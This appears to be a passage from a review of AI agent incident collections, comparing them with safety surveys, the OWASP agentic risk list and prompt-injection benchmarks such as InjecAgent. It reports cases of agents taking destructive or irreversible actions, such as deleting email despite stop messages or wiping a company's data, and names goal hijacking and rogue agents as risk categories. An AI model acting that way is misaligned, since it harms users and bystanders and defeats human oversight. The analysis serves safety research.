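The recorded failures to stop an agent have mostly had more ordinary causes than the resistance to shutdown described in the alignment surveys. For instance, when Summer Yue's messages failed to stop OpenClaw from deleting email, the software may simply have held her messages until the run ended. The problem is older than language model agents. In a 2018 case, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

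Handing a problem to a human can fail too. In the case study by He and colleagues, the shop assistant Eva handles complaints and passes them to human management "when necessary". The survey lists this as one of Eva's abilities but does not discuss what happens if Eva fails to recognize that a complaint needs a human.

The surveys contain even less about repairing harm. Deng and colleagues observe that a wrong action in the physical world can do irreversible harm, and that cooperating agents could help catch irreversible commands. Both points concern prevention, and neither addresses what an affected person can do afterward.

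Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The loss was small, but the incident illustrates their argument that an undo button works only if the original action saved what is needed to reverse it, so designers have to provide for this before the agent runs.

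### Permission that outlives its purpose

Deng and colleagues warned about excess permissions. The Carnegie Mellon category also covers permissions that were reasonable when granted but remain in force after the reason for them has gone.

Microsoft Copilot, for example, could still return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The registry appears to include this event as one of its two responsible disclosures with realized harm, because private content and working credentials had leaked. The repositories were public when Copilot first had access to them, so a check of its permissions at that time would have found nothing wrong.

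Wang and colleagues also put the Amazon outage caused by Kiro in this category. It seems a weaker example because Kiro had the engineer's elevated access from the start of the task. If other incidents in the category are similar, its total of 44 overstates how often authority spread over time.

### People who never used the agent

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found harm to outsiders among the high-autonomy incidents, though they give no count and it is not one of the 12 modes. The gym member and the customers who arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's clients are examples of such outsiders.

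The surveys mostly lack the ordinary case in which one person's agent, doing an everyday task, causes a loss to a particular stranger. Anwar and colleagues come close to excluding this case when they define trustworthiness as the absence of accidental harm to the user, though their broader definition of safety is not limited to users. The surveys do include other harms to outsiders. The slow social harms in Chan and colleagues' paper fall largely on people who never chose the system, and Deng and colleagues describe an agent that turns a pedestrian light green while the cars also have a green light.

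The omission matters in practice because most safeguards rely on the user, who sees the approval prompt, can stop the agent and may be able to restore a file. A stranger affected by the agent can do none of this and may not know that an agent was involved.

### The OWASP list

OWASP is an open community known for its lists of common software security risks. In December 2025, it announced a list for agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and a board of outside experts reviewed it.

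| OWASP category | Closest entry in the surveys | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Goal hijacking, planted instructions | yes |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Harm through tools | yes |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Excess permissions | in part |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain threats | yes |
| Unexpected code execution | Remote code execution by prompt injection | yes |
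| Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned memory | yes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | False information from other agents | in part |
| Cascading failures | Errors that spread between agents | yes |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Overreliance | yes |
| Rogue agents | Deception and power-seeking | yes |

Every incident category has at least a partial counterpart in the surveys. The two that match only partly are agents that inherit someone else's identity and attackers who alter messages between agents. Deng and colleagues had discussed interception between an agent and its tools, but not between agents.

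This supports the surveys less than it appears to, because the OWASP list came later and from the same field, so its contributors could draw on much of the same research. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the list "are not theoretical", but their announcement gives examples for only six of the ten, and one of those examples, EchoLeak, has no known victims.

The OWASP list also has no category for a failed attempt to stop an agent, for irreparable damage, or for an honest mistake about an unclear request. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one OWASP category to each of the 451 registry records within the list's scope, but some of the categories are broad enough to fit almost anything. Under their rules, "rogue agents" includes both agents that exceed their authorized scope and agents that criminals operate. Tighter limits set by the user would help with the first kind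 but not the second, because the user wants the harm and the agent may be perfectly obedient.

### Why attack tests miss accidents

The prompt injection test InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, which combine 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that these cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve types of system: workplace assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). The more serious limitation is that every case begins with an attacker, so the test cannot detect any of the failures in the registry's no-adversary group.

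The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could have earned a perfect score on this test by ignoring every planted instruction, and still have assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the test system. None of the cases checks for that kind of assumption, and adding another thousand attacks would not change that.

Kumar and colleagues suggest tests with no attacker that vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery. For example, a tester could give an agent the same cleanup job twice, once with a token for the test system only and once with a token for the whole account, and check whether the live data survives.

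The gap is partial, because ToolEmu tested underspecified requests without an attacker in 2023, and Ji and colleagues did something similar for Claude Code's auto mode. Kumar and colleagues audited only InjecAgent in this way. AgentDojo includes ordinary tasks, but only to measure usefulness, and its security cases all involve attacks. AgentHarm starts from a malicious user.

Wang and colleagues also object that safety benchmarks, including tests of accidents, usually fix the user's role and score the model. Such benchmarks can't show whether a real user could have noticed, stopped or reversed the problem. The researchers propose testing the same model on the same task while changing how people deploy the agent. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have answered the request for cheap eggs with a list and bought nothing.

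### Limits of both collections

Neither collection counts how often people used agents without trouble, so neither can give a failure rate. If use grew tenfold while incidents doubled, the risk per use would fall by 80%, but the collections would show only the doubling. Both also depend on what becomes public. METR's catalog includes incidents that came to light only because AI companies gave it special access.

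Many records lack details that would help prevent a repeat. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked. The registry has no usable information on what access the agents' tools had. Wang and colleagues found that the databases they used do not record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether anyone could reverse the harm, or who suffered it.

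The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Some of the differences between low- and high-autonomy incidents may therefore come from newer products, or from what journalists now choose to report.

Kumar and colleagues also searched incident databases, and some well-known cases, including Replit, appear in both collections. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation either.

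Employees of a company that sells agent security products compiled the registry, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous and existing tests look inadequate. Their strict definition of realized harm works against the first interest, because it excludes nearly all the disclosed flaws from the harm count. They also provide their data and code so that others can check them. But their planned process for correcting records independently of their employer was not yet running when they froze the data.
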